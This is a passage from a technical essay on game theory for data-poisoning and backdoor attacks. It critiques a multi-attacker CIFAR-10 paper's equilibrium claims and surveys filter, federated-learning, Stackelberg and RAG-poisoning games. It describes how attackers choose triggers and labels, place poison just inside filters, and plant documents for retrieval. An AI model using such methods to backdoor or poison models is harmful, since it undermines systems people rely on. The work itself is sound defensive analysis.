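| **No shared labels** | 8.6 | 12.3 | The two with different labels |
| **All labels shared** | 54.2 | 18.1 | The two with a common label |
| **Random triggers** | 40.3 | 20.3 | The first three |
| **Orthogonal triggers** | 12.2 | 8.8 | The last three |

Nine of the ten numbers are correct. The other, 13.7, should be 14.5, but the mistake doesn't affect the equilibrium. Datta and Shadbolt posted only one version of the preprint, so there is no later, corrected table.

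In this matrix, the cell for random triggers and the defence is a saddle point because its value, 20.3, is the highest in the right-hand column and lower than the 40.3 beside it. The method was therefore sound, and the problem is with the rows.

Choosing one row of a payoff matrix must rule out the others, but these rows overlap. Five attackers with random triggers and a common label belong to the first, third and fourth rows, which list payoffs of 13.7, 18.1 and 20.3 against the defence, but their actual payoff was 27.4.

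The claim that the defence is dominant fails even with no shared labels, where the defence raises the collective ASR from 8.6% to 12.3%. This average increase understates the effect on random triggers, because it combines a rise of 8.8 points for them with a fall of 1.2 points for orthogonal triggers.

Datta and Shadbolt also argue that attackers who face a defence do better on average if they don't coordinate their labels. They probably compared the 20.3% for random triggers with the 18.1% for shared labels. But the 18.1% is an average that includes 8.8% for orthogonal triggers, which did badly with any labels. Coordination helped attackers with random triggers, whose collective ASR was 27.4% when they shared a label, against 15.4% and 18.1% for the other two label arrangements.

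Another of their reasons is that the defence cuts the payoff from a common label from 93.7 to 27.4. That drop is a good reason for the defender to use the defence, but it gives the attackers no reason to switch, because they can't get the 93.7 back by choosing another row. Once the attackers expect the defence, only the entries in its column matter to them.

The caption of the published matrix describes (20.3, 79.7) as an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. If the attackers' team uses random triggers and mixes the three label arrangements equally, it gets the published payoff of 20.3. It would gain 7.1 points, over a third of that payoff, by always using a common label instead. The published profile is therefore an equilibrium only to within 7.1 points.

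Either value is also hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which puts the equilibrium attack success rate at the lower bound, 10% in these games. The published equilibrium is twice that, and the saddle point nearly three times. Subtracting the 10 points that Datta and Shadbolt allow for images already in the target class leaves 10.3 and 17.4 points, whereas the abstract implies about zero.

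### What equal weights assume

An average over label arrangements could still be meaningful if the attackers didn't choose their labels. For example, an attacker who wants stop signs classified as speed limit signs has a fixed target label. The arrangement then depends on who happens to attack, and the attackers' expected ASR is the average over arrangements, weighted by how often each occurs. Weighting the three arrangements equally assumes that all five attackers want the same label in a third of games.

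Suppose instead that each attacker's target is equally likely to be any of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, independently of the others. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. All five labels differ in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 of them, or 30.2%. Exactly one pair matches in 50,400, or 50.4%, because there are ten ways to choose the two attackers and 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to assign the labels. All five match in ten combinations, or 0.01%.

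Equal weights therefore count the common label more than three thousand times too often for attackers like these. Of the published average of 40.3% for random triggers without a defence, 31.2 points come from the one game in which every attacker wanted "deer".

The games with different labels and with one matching pair cover 80.6% of the combinations. Within that share, they have weights of 0.375 and 0.625. For random triggers, the expected ASRs are

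no defence: 0.375 × 6.6 + 0.625 × 20.5 = 15.3

defence: 0.375 × 15.4 + 0.625 × 18.1 = 17.1.

The same weights give 11.0 and 8.7 for orthogonal triggers, so a team that chooses only its kind of trigger faces this matrix:

| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Random triggers** | 15.3 | 17.1 |
| **Orthogonal triggers** | 11.0 | 8.7 |

With the new weights, random triggers are still dominant for the attackers, but the defender's best response is now to do nothing. The saddle point moves to the top left cell, and the value of the game changes to 15.3. However, a difference of 1.8 points between two columns may well be noise.

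Datta and Shadbolt used only five of the ten labels in these games. If the five attackers choose independently among five labels, the result reverses again. All their labels differ 3.84% of the time and exactly one pair matches 38.4% of the time, so the game with one matching pair gets ten times the weight of the game with all labels different. The expected ASRs for random triggers are then about 19.2% without the defence and 17.8% with it, so the defender should use the defence.

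If these are the only two arrangements, the defence raises the expected ASR when all labels differ in more than about 22% of games. The threshold comes from the two rows of the six-row matrix. The defence adds 8.8 points when all labels differ and removes 2.4 when two match, so the effects cancel when games with a matching pair are about 3.6 times as common as games without one.

The unmeasured arrangements could also change the result. With ten possible labels, they make up 19.4% of cases and include two matching pairs and three attackers with the same label. If the defence lowered the collective ASR in those cases by about 7 points on average, it would break even overall. That is quite possible, since it removed 66 points when all five attackers had the same label. With five possible labels, the unmeasured arrangements are more than half of all cases, so the matrix can't show whether a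 defender facing such attackers should use the defence.

Even the second row is a poor guide to what happens when two attackers share a label. Without a defence, the two attackers targeting "deer" had ASRs of 16.4% and 8.3%. Most of the row's average came from the "bird" attacker, who shared a label with nobody and had an ASR of 62.2%. Datta and Shadbolt observe that the pair gained no advantage over the other attackers. If the "bird" attacker's ASR had been below 50%, the defence would have raised the average in this row too.

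Real attackers may not spread their targets evenly over the labels. Nearly everyone who poisons a spam filter wants the label "not spam", and nearly everyone who poisons a malware classifier wants "harmless". Attackers would then normally share a label without agreeing to. If the payoffs in such a system resembled those on CIFAR-10, the relevant row would be the one with 93.7 and 27.4, and the defence would be well worth having.

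### A definition that no cell can meet

The appendix to the game paper includes a formal definition of equilibrium. Let *f*(*q*, *u*) be the collective ASR when the attackers choose *q* and the defender chooses *u*. As printed, the definition takes the profiles that two sets have in common:

{profiles (*q*, *u*) with the highest *f*} ∩ {profiles (*q*, *u*) with the lowest *f*}.

The mistake is to define both sets by optimising over both players' choices. In the six-row matrix, the first set contains only the cell with 93.7 and the second only the cell with 6.6, so they don't overlap. In any game, a profile in both sets would have both the highest and the lowest ASR in the matrix, which is possible only if all the entries are equal.

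In a correct definition, each side optimises its own choice and takes the other side's choice as given. A profile (*q*\*, *u*\*) is an equilibrium if

*q*\* gives the highest *f*(*q*, *u*\*) among all *q*, and

*u*\* gives the lowest *f*(*q*\*, *u*) among all *u*.

Iimura writes the same condition as a pair of inequalities, which in this notation become

*f*(*q*, *u*\*) ≤ *f*(*q*\*, *u*\*) ≤ *f*(*q*\*, *u*) for every *q* and every *u*.

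Intersecting two sets works with this correction. The first set contains the attackers' best response to each column, which are the cells 93.7 and 27.4. The second contains the defender's best response to each row, which are the six cells 6.6, 18.1, 27.4, 9.3, 8.3 and 8.8. Only the 27.4 cell is in both sets.

Another problem with the paper's description in words is that it assumes each side has a dominant strategy. Datta and Shadbolt write that each side's payoff is the highest it can get against the other side's dominant strategy. A pair of dominant strategies is an equilibrium, but many games have equilibria without any dominant strategies, and in the six-row matrix only the attackers' team has a dominant strategy. An equilibrium requires only that each side's strategy be a best response to the strategy the other side actually uses.

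Applying the correct definition to the matrix of averages gives the published 20.3, so neither slip explains that figure. Datta and Shadbolt seem to have looked for best responses in practice, despite the formula they give.

### Attackers without a defender

For a game among attackers only, Datta and Shadbolt define the equilibrium as the highest collective payoff in the matrix. In the undefended column of the six-row matrix, that is the 93.7% for a common label. This is the best the attackers could do by coordinating their choices. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, because one attacker may gain by switching alone.

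An invented game shows how far apart the two can be. Two attackers each choose a faint or a dense trigger.

| | B uses a faint trigger | B uses a dense trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses a faint trigger** | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
| **A uses a dense trigger** | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

Collective ASR is highest, at 60%, when both attackers use faint triggers. But either attacker could then raise its own ASR to 80% by switching to a dense trigger. The only equilibrium is for both to use dense triggers, which gives a collective ASR of 30%. By the paper's definition, the equilibrium would instead be the top left cell, where both triggers are faint, even though either attacker could gain by switching.

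Nobody tested how much an attacker in the measured games could gain by leaving the coordinated optimum, but the measured ASRs put an upper bound on that gain. With random triggers, a common label and no defence, the five attackers had ASRs between 89.3% and 97.6%. An ASR can't exceed 100%, so none of them could gain more than 10.7 points by switching. The coordinated optimum is therefore close to an equilibrium in this game.

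This argument is almost uninformative when the defence is used, because the attacker with an ASR of 12.9% could in principle gain 87.1 points by switching to another label.

The paper's definition works better if every attacker wants a high collective ASR and doesn't care whose backdoor succeeds. No attacker can then improve on the highest entry in the matrix, so that cell is always an equilibrium, but there may be others. Suppose the collective ASR is 90% if everyone targets "deer", 60% if everyone targets "frog" and 10% otherwise. Attackers all targeting "frog" are also in equilibrium, because any one of them who switched target, even to "deer", would lower the collective ASR to 10%.

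### Teams that can't toss a coin together

Attackers who share a payoff and face a defender are a standard subject in game theory. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies a team whose members all receive the same payoff and a single adversary who wants that payoff to be low. Iimura explains that the members can talk before the game but not during it, so they can agree on a plan, including how each of them will randomise, but can't base their choices on a shared coin toss. Once play starts, a member can depart from the plan only alone.

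Let *x*ᵢ be member *i*'s strategy, which may be a random mixture, *y* the adversary's strategy and *U* the common payoff. The team chooses the strategies that give it the best guaranteed result:

maximise, over *x*₁, …, *x*_N, the lowest value of *U*(*x*₁, …, *x*_N, *y*) over all *y*.

von Stengel and Koller proved that, in a game with finitely many strategies, every plan that achieves this maximum is part of a Nash equilibrium, called a team-maxmin equilibrium. They also showed that no other equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. The concept therefore tells a team which of several equilibria to aim for.

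The poisoning game fits this description if each attacker's payoff is the collective ASR *m*. In Iimura's version, the adversary's payoff is minus the sum of the members' payoffs, or −N*m*, which gives the same incentives as Datta and Shadbolt's 1 − *m*. Datta and Shadbolt's attackers are not a team in this sense, because each wants a high individual ASR.

The coin-toss game from the discussion of payoffs is a simple example. Its two attackers succeed only if they use the same kind of trigger and the defender blocks the other kind. If they use patches with probabilities *a* and *b*, their ASR is

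*ab* if the defender blocks spread triggers

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if the defender blocks patches.

The product of these two ASRs is *a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*). Neither factor can be larger than ¼, so the product is at most 1/16, and the two ASRs can't both be above ¼. Separate coin tosses make both ASRs exactly ¼, so they give the attackers their best guarantee and are the attackers' part of a team-maxmin equilibrium.

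Against two coin-tossing attackers, the ASR is 25% whichever kind of trigger the defender blocks, but the defender must block each kind half the time for the strategies to form an equilibrium. If the defender blocks patches 60% of the time, an attacker who switches to always using a spread trigger matches its partner half the time and gets through in 60% of those cases, which raises the ASR to 30%. Iimura notes the same feature in an example from the 1997 paper, where many adversary strategies minimise the team's payoff but only one belongs in the equilibrium.

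Even the fair coin protects the defender only against attackers who switch one at a time. If both move to patches together, they succeed whenever the defender blocks spread triggers, which is half the time. Iimura reports that von Stengel and Koller stressed this weakness. The attackers can guarantee themselves the 25%, but they can get more if they change their plan together.

A shared coin toss would double the guarantee to 50%, because it turns the two attackers into a single player. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) describes the same reduction for teams in general. The advantage grows quickly with team size. If five attackers must all use the same kind of trigger, separate coin tosses guarantee only (½)⁵ = 3.1%, while a shared toss still guarantees 50%.

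*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) suggests that this equilibrium suits a single agent who controls several resources that can't communicate with one another. In data poisoning, that could be one attacker who sets up several accounts, then leaves them to contribute data on their own.

The team's best row in the measured matrix is a fixed plan in which everyone uses a random trigger and the label "deer". Attackers who agree on this plan once, before they contribute their data, can guarantee a collective ASR of 27.4% against both of the defender's options. They could not guarantee more by using a shared coin toss to choose between plans.

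A larger game, in which each attacker picks its own label and kind of trigger, contains many combinations without measured payoffs. One of them might guarantee the team more than 27.4%. If none does, the theorem implies that the plan is part of an equilibrium. Because the defence is the defender's only best response to the plan, no attacker could then raise the collective ASR against the defence by switching alone, though it might still raise its own ASR.

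All of this assumes that the attackers can talk beforehand. In the original game they don't know one another, and ten possible common labels would be equally attractive to them. If each picked one at random, all five would choose the same label once in 10,000 games on average. They might do better by choosing a conspicuous label, such as the first in the list, but the defender could guess it too. Datta and Shadbolt warn that whatever attackers share to cooperate can also help those who want to stop them. A defender who learned that the label was "deer" could search the pictures of deer for random noise, which would add a third column to the matrix.

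## Solving games in which no choice is dominant

The measured matrix was easy to solve because the attackers' team had a dominant strategy, but in many poisoning games neither side has one. The two sides' best responses may then form a cycle, as in the invented game with a filter that missed patch triggers, so that the only equilibria involve randomisation.

### Poison at the edge of a filter

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) analyses such a circle for plain sabotage. The defender finds the centre of the training data and deletes every example farther from it than a radius θ. The attacker has N poisoned examples and chooses how far from the centre to put each one. An example farther from the centre does more damage if it survives, but the filter is more likely to delete it.

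Let E(r) be the damage from one surviving poisoned example at distance r, and Γ(θ) the accuracy that the defender loses by deleting genuine examples. The attacker's payoff is

(sum of E(r) over all poisoned examples with r ≤ θ) + Γ(θ),

and the defender's payoff is minus this amount. A zero-sum game is reasonable here, because a saboteur also benefits when the filter itself harms the model. A backdoor attacker wouldn't, so in a backdoor game Γ belongs only in the defender's payoff.

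Suppose the defender uses a fixed radius. The attacker's best response is to put all N examples just inside it. The defender can then delete them all by shrinking the radius slightly, losing almost no genuine data, and the attacker moves the examples inwards again. Eventually they are so close to the centre that they do less damage than the filter does. The defender then prefers no filter, and the attacker moves the examples all the way out.

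Ou and Samavi claim in their abstract to prove that no pure equilibrium exists, but in their proposition they state only that one is "very unlikely". One could exist if the defender set the filter at the distance below which poison does no damage. The defender would keep it there only if tightening it began to hurt the defender at exactly the same distance, which Ou and Samavi consider too rare to matter.

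A random radius breaks the circle because the attacker no longer knows where the edge is. In equilibrium, all the radii in the defender's mixture must be equally attractive to the attacker:

(probability that the filter is at least this wide) × E(this radius) = the same number for every radius.

If one radius gave the attacker a lower payoff than another, the attacker would place no poisoned points there. The defender could then widen the filter at that radius and keep more genuine data without extra risk.

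The algorithm starts with a fixed number of radii and computes the probabilities that satisfy this condition. It then adjusts the radii in small steps to reduce the defender's expected loss,

N × E(smallest radius) + average of Γ over the mixture.

The first term includes only the smallest radius because examples just inside it always survive, and the condition makes every other placement equally good for the attacker. As printed, the loop continues while the change in the loss is *below* a threshold, which must be a misprint.

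Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. With two radii, the defender deleted 5.8% of the data with probability 51.2% and 15.7% with probability 48.8%, and the classifier was 85.6% accurate. Accuracy rose to 86.1% with three radii and changed little with up to five. Both results beat every fixed filter they tried. The fixed filters faced an attacker who knew the exact radius, so the advantage depends on keeping the random draw secret.

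The evidence for the third radius is weak, because the improvement amounts to about seven of the 1,381 test emails. The two sets of probabilities are also hard to reconcile. In the first mixture, an example just inside the 5.8% filter survives 51.2% of the time and one inside the 15.7% filter always survives, so the inner example must do about half as much damage. The second mixture uses filters of 5.8%, 9.4% and 16.3% with equal probability, so an example inside the 16.3% filter must do a third as much damage as one inside the 5.8% filter. For both mixtures to be right, damage would have to fall by 35% between the 15.7% and 16.3% filters. It is more likely that the algorithm had not converged in at least one of the two runs.

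The attacker doesn't need to randomise in this game. If damage adds up example by example, putting half of the examples at each of two distances has the same average effect as tossing a coin to choose one distance for all of them. Several independent attackers could produce such a spread without planning it, but it would be part of an equilibrium only if the proportions were right.

Applying this model to the multi-attacker backdoor game would replace the choice between defence and no defence with a range of filter strengths. With five strengths and six rows, this would require training 30 models instead of 12. If the attackers are treated as a team, linear programming (a standard optimisation method) can find the mixed equilibrium almost instantly. Ou and Samavi estimated E and Γ from runs with fixed filters instead of measuring every combination, and they list this as a limitation. This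 is riskier with rival backdoors, because deleting one attacker's examples can strengthen another's backdoor.

### When attacking and defending cost something

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) includes costs for both attacker and defender, whereas attacking has no cost in the previous two games. Vehicles exchange safety messages and jointly train a classifier to detect false ones. The attacker gives some harmless messages the features of malicious ones without changing their labels, so that the model learns to accept false messages with those features. Before training, the defender looks for mismatches between features and labels, then relabels or deletes the suspicious messages.

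Let r_A be the attack success rate (ASR) without the defence and r_D the ASR with it. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence** | −r_D − c_D, r_D − c_A | −c_D, 0 |
| **No defence** | −r_A, r_A − c_A | 0, 0 |

In the text, Sagduyu and colleagues describe the defender's reward as the *reduction* in ASR, but in the table it is minus the remaining ASR. The defender's choice is the same either way, because the two versions differ by the same amount, r_A, in both cells of the "attack" column.

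The equilibrium depends on how the costs compare with the measured ASRs:

| Equilibrium | Condition |
|---|---|
| Attack, defence | c_A ≤ r_D and c_D ≤ r_A − r_D |
| Attack, no defence | c_A ≤ r_A and c_D ≥ r_A − r_D |
| No attack, no defence | c_A ≥ r_A |
| Mixed | r_D < c_A < r_A and 0 < c_D < r_A − r_D |

The missing combination, a defence without an attack, is never an equilibrium if defending costs anything, because the defender would save money by stopping.

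In the experiments, ASR rose with the number of poisoned vehicles when there was no defence, but stayed low with the defence. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case, so Sagduyu and colleagues leave it out of the payoffs. They conclude that a more effective defence moves the game towards no attack. They also find that an attacker with more poisoned vehicles attacks over a wider range of costs, so a larger attack can offset a better defence.

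A single player, the attacker, decides whether to use all the poisoned vehicles or none. Their number is a fixed parameter. Because the cost c_A doesn't depend on it, an attacker who could choose the number would poison as many vehicles as possible.

Suppose that r_A = 0.6, r_D = 0.2, c_A = 0.3 and c_D = 0.1. The payoffs are then:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence** | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.1, 0 |
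| **No defence** | −0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

Without a defence, the attacker gains by attacking. If the attacker attacks, the defender prefers to defend. The attacker then loses 0.1 by attacking, so it stops. Once it stops, the defender gains 0.1 by dropping the defence, so no cell is stable.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probability makes the *other* side indifferent. If the defender defends with probability *d*, an attack yields 0.6 − 0.4*d* − 0.3 on average, which is zero when *d* = 0.75. If the attacker attacks with probability *a*, defending prevents an average loss of 0.4*a* and costs 0.1, so the defender is indifferent when *a* = 0.25. In general,

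*d* = (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D)

*a* = c_D / (r_A − r_D).

The attacker's average payoff is 0 and the defender's is −0.15.

Each side's probability therefore depends on the other side's cost. If the attacker's cost c_A rises to 0.4, the attacker attacks just as often as before, but the defender needs to defend only half the time. If the defender's cost c_D falls to 0.05, the defender defends just as often, but attacks become half as frequent.

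This mixture is less safe than one in a zero-sum game, where the defender's mixture limits the loss whatever the attacker does. Here, if the attacker attacks every time, defending 75% of the time gives the defender an average payoff of −0.375, while always defending would give −0.3.

The 2021 measurements from Oxford fit the same table. Against a lone attacker on CIFAR-10, agent augmentation (simulating additional attackers) lowered the ASR from 92.5% to 7.4% and clean accuracy by 13.7 points. If the defender values a point of ASR and a point of clean accuracy equally, and attacking costs the attacker the equivalent of 30 points of ASR, then in equilibrium the defender uses agent augmentation 73% of the time and the attacker attacks 16% of the time. The equilibrium is mixed for any attack cost between 7.4 and 92.5 points.

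### How many attackers would take part?

Costs also limit how many attackers join in, because each new one reduces the success of the others. Suppose there are five interchangeable potential attackers, each attack costs 30 points, and the collective ASRs are those from the 2021 experiment with one to five attackers on CIFAR-10. Two attackers average 47.4%, so each gains 17.4 points. A third would lower the average to 28.9%, and each would then lose 1.1 points, so exactly two attack in a pure equilibrium.

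There are ten such equilibria, one for each pair, and attackers who don't know one another can't agree on which pair it should be. They could instead all attack with the same probability *q*. An attacker's average ASR is then

85.0(1 − *q*)⁴ + 47.4 × 4*q*(1 − *q*)³ + 28.9 × 6*q*²(1 − *q*)² + 13.1 × 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + 12.7*q*⁴,

where each term covers one possible number of rivals. This equals the cost of 30 when *q* is about 0.53, so between two and three of the five attack on average, and none of them gains anything overall. The true numbers could be higher, because dilution may explain part of the fall in ASR, and real newcomers might bring their own data.

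If the attackers act as a team that always takes part, including costs requires no new experiments, because the experimenter can subtract them from the measured ASRs. If each attacker may stay out, the experimenter has to measure ASRs for every number of participants from one to five, with and without the defence, which takes ten models for each combination of trigger type and label arrangement.

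### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it before responding. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) describes the leader's problem as choosing the best action in anticipation of the follower's response. Whether the follower can see the leader's choice matters more than who acts first, so poisoning counts as a simultaneous game as long as the defender can't detect it.

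The payoffs from the example with costs show how much the order can matter:

| What one side sees before choosing | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.15 | 0 |
| Whether the defender is defending | −0.1 | 0 |
| The probability that the defender defends | about −0.075 | 0 |
| Whether the attacker has attacked | 0 | 0 |
| The probability that the attacker attacks | −0.15 | about 0.075 |

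In the second row, the defender publishes a training procedure that includes the defence. The attacker does not attack, and the defender loses only the 0.1 for defending. The commitment has to be binding, because a defender who expects no attack is tempted to skip the defence. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) describes a system that makes such a commitment by putting its threshold for accepting data in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. The adversary can read it before generating any data.

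The defender does still better in the third row by committing to defend 75% of the time. The attacker is then indifferent, so the result depends on the tie-breaking convention. Under the strong, or optimistic, convention, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and doesn't attack. Under the weak, or pessimistic, convention, it attacks, and the defender's payoff falls to −0.375. The defender can avoid this risk by defending 76% of the time.

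This works only if the attacker knows the probability but not the outcome of the draw. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that in practice followers more often see the action the leader actually took. An attacker who could see each draw would attack only when the defender was not defending, which is a quarter of the time. The defender's average payoff would then be −0.225, which is lower than its payoff from always defending.

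In the fourth row, the defender can detect an attack before deciding whether to defend. The defender would defend against any attack and the attacker would lose 0.1, so the attacker doesn't attack and the defender has no need to defend. A reliable test for poison that takes few resources would therefore be worth more to this defender than any announcement. In the last row, the defender knows only how common attacks are, so the attacker can attack slightly less than 25% of the time, too rarely to justify a defence.

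In the game by Ou and Samavi, publishing a fixed filter radius would be a mistake, because the attacker would place every poisoned example just inside it. No announcement would deter the attacker, since attacking carries no penalty in this game. Publishing the probabilities with which the defender chooses each radius would do no harm, because the game is zero-sum and this mixture already gives the defender the best payoff it can guarantee.

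A defender who retrains regularly may reveal its choices without announcing them. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026), which considers a defender facing several attackers in each round, warns against deterministic defences based on the frequency of past attacks. Adaptive attackers can predict such a defence and attack whatever it leaves uncovered. *StratFL* (2026) models repeated federated training in which the server and an attacker can't observe each other's decisions, and each keeps updating its beliefs about the other's.

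In the multi-attacker game, a defender who moves first would have to predict how the attackers respond to one another as well as to the defence. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that no follower's payoff depends on what the other followers do, but the backfiring effect violates that assumption. The defender would need to find the equilibria among the attackers for each mixture it might publish and, if there were several, guess which one they would play. A team of attackers is much simpler to handle because it counts as a single follower. With six rows, the defender can solve one linear program per row to find the best mixture that makes the team prefer that row, and then choose the best of the six mixtures.

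### One attacker and several learners

Many organisations may train on the same scraped dataset, so one attacker can face several defenders. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) studies a related game in which the attacker changes the inputs to trained models instead of poisoning the training data. The learners choose linear regression models simultaneously. The attacker then sees all the models and picks a single set of changes to use against every learner, much as a spammer sends one template to many companies.

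Tong and colleagues solve the game backwards. They derive a formula for the attacker's best response and substitute it into the learners' costs, which leaves a simultaneous game among *n* learners. Because those costs are too complicated to work with, they use an upper bound instead. Apart from a constant, learner *i*'s cost becomes

(error on clean data) + K × [(wᵢ · w₁)² + … + (wᵢ · w_n)²],

where wᵢ is the list of weights in learner *i*'s model. K is larger when the attacker modifies more inputs, wants predictions farther from the truth, or can change inputs more cheaply.

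This approximate game has a single equilibrium, in which all learners use the same weights *w*. Each can compute them alone by minimising

(error on clean data) + K × (n + 1)/2 × |w|⁴.

This problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a false minimum, and adding learners doesn't make it harder to solve.

However, each learner ignores the harm that its large weights do to the others by making the shared attack stronger. If the learners chose a common model together, they would minimise the same expression with K × *n* in place of K × (*n* + 1)/2. With five learners, the penalty on large weights would be 5K instead of 3K.

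In experiments with five learners, Tong and colleagues predicted wine quality, Boston house prices and how malicious PDF files were. The equilibrium models were generally more accurate under attack than ordinary regression and two standard variants, even when the learners misjudged the attacker. Overestimating the attacker was safer than underestimating it. On the PDF data without an attack, one of the standard variants did better than the equilibrium models.

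Adding more defenders to the multi-attacker poisoning game would take little extra computation. If each defender trains separately on the same joint dataset, the ASR on one defender's model doesn't depend on what the others choose. An experimenter could therefore train one model for each combination of dataset, architecture and defence, and reuse the result for every defender who chooses that combination. The attackers' problem would change more, because a trigger would have to work on many different models. The convex shortcut wouldn't apply, since it relies on linear models.

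### Games with several independent attackers

Several infected devices can work for a single attacker. In *XFED* (2026), infected devices poison a federated model without communicating, but the malware gives them all the same objective, so they act more like a team than like rivals.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise has one adversary, which sets a poison rate for each client it controls. The server reduces a client's weight gradually as its poison rate ρ rises, so the adversary's payoff from that client is roughly proportional to *b*ρ − λρ², where *b* is the client's weight without any poison and λ is the strength of detection. The payoff is highest at ρ = *b*/(2λ). The approximate game has a pure equilibrium, unlike the game with the sharp-edged filter, where a tiny change in distance decides whether an example is kept.

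Other recent work does include attackers with conflicting goals. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines attackers, such as those working for rival sides in an election, who plant documents in a collection that a language model searches for answers. It recommends testing each attack both alone and against competitors. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studies groups of users who change their own data to influence a model, and finds that two groups can undermine each other.

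Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, prove how well such groups must do at least. Each group adds a signal to its data and gives that data a chosen label, as a backdoor attacker does. Suppose that the signals never occur in ordinary data and that the classifier gives each input the label it has most often in training. For group *i*, the bound then becomes

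success ≥ 1 − overlap × (share of data from groups with other labels) / (share from group *i*),

where "overlap" is an upper limit on how often another group's altered inputs fall among group *i*'s.

With five equal groups and five different labels, the lower bound on each group's success rate is 1 − 4 × overlap. If the overlap is 10%, each group succeeds at least 60% of the time, but from 25% upwards the bound is zero or negative and so gives no guarantee. If all groups share a label, the penalty for overlap disappears. This agrees with the Oxford result that five attackers with random triggers averaged 93.7% success with a common label and 6.6% with different ones.

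The bound can't predict the 6.6%, though. Two images with different random-pixel triggers are practically never identical, so the overlap is close to zero and every attacker should succeed. The theory assumes a classifier that has learned the right label for each altered input, but the real network seems to have treated different random patterns as the same kind of noise. If one could measure overlap in the network's representations, the formula might estimate payoffs without training a model for every profile. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) estimates the conflicts between groups from finite samples, which is a step towards measuring overlap.

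Battiloro and colleagues take the groups' strategies as given and don't look for an equilibrium. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) solves for one. Its players might be organisations that supply training data to align a language model with their values. Each player chooses a position, the model's position is a weighted combination of all of them, and each player wants that combination to be as close as possible to its own target.

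Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 6, and the model takes the average. If their targets are 1 and 5 and they honestly choose those numbers, the average is 3. But each can move the average towards its target by exaggerating, and in the only equilibrium they choose 0 and 6, which also average 3. Wu and colleagues prove that when all targets differ, at most one player in a pure equilibrium does not take the most extreme position. If there is such a player, the model ends up exactly at that player's target. This resembles the escalation in the Oxford experiments, where attackers did no better on average when they all poisoned more.

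This game always has a pure equilibrium. Whenever one player changes position, its loss changes by the same amount as a single function shared by all players, so minimising that function finds an equilibrium. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses the same property to show that a game among several attackers has exactly one equilibrium, although those attackers don't poison training data.

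Neither game provides a solution that applies directly to rival backdoors. In the influencers game, the model simply combines what it receives and no defender makes a choice. An ASR also isn't a weighted average of the attackers' positions, and without such structure, finding an equilibrium is much harder. Wu and colleagues note that computing an equilibrium of a general finite game is PPAD-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every game. Before computing an equilibrium for five interchangeable attackers with the options from the 2022 experiments, an experimenter would need to train about 14 million models to provide the input.

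## Checking whether an equilibrium can be relied on

The saddle point of the six-row matrix depends on 12 collective attack success rates (ASRs), each apparently measured on a single trained model. Retraining the models with different random seeds would give somewhat different ASRs and might move the equilibrium to another cell.

The same problem arises whenever researchers get payoffs from simulations instead of formulas. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys the methods for dealing with it and gives three reasons why a game built this way can differ from the real one: the simulation simplifies reality, it includes only some of the possible strategies, and its payoffs contain random error. In the poisoning game, the simulation is a model trained on CIFAR-10 with artificial attackers.

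### How far errors can move an equilibrium

Wellman and colleagues judge a strategy profile by its regret, the most that any player could gain by switching strategy alone. In a δ-equilibrium, the regret is at most δ. (Game theorists usually write ε, but that letter already stands for the perturbation rate.)

Suppose every measured payoff is within δ of its true value. If a player switches alone from an equilibrium of the measured game, then

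true payoff after switching ≤ measured payoff after switching + δ

≤ measured equilibrium payoff + δ

≤ true equilibrium payoff + 2δ.

An equilibrium of the measured game is therefore a 2δ-equilibrium of the true game. This also holds for mixed strategies, because averaging payoffs can't increase the largest error. By the same argument, every equilibrium of the true game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the measured one, so a list of all the measured game's 2δ-equilibria includes every true equilibrium.

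In the six-row matrix, the attackers' second-best row against the defence is 9.3 points below the saddle point, and the defender would lose 66.3 points by dropping the defence. The cell therefore remains a saddle point as long as no entry is wrong by more than 4.65 points.

Larger errors are quite possible, since the 2021 experiments gave 12.7% and 22.3% for what looks like the same game. If errors can reach 10 points, any cell in which no player gains more than 20 points by switching could be the true equilibrium. All six cells with the defence meet this condition, and none of the six without it do. The measurements are therefore good evidence for using this defence rather than none, but weak evidence about what the attackers will do.

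### How many models to train

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. With *n* runs per cell, the chance of an error larger than δ is at most 2 × exp(−2*n*δ²). For 95% confidence in all 12 cells at once, 12 times this chance must be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln(2 × 12 / 0.05) / (2δ²).

With δ = 0.05, this comes to 6.174 / 0.005, or 1,235 runs per cell and 14,820 in total.

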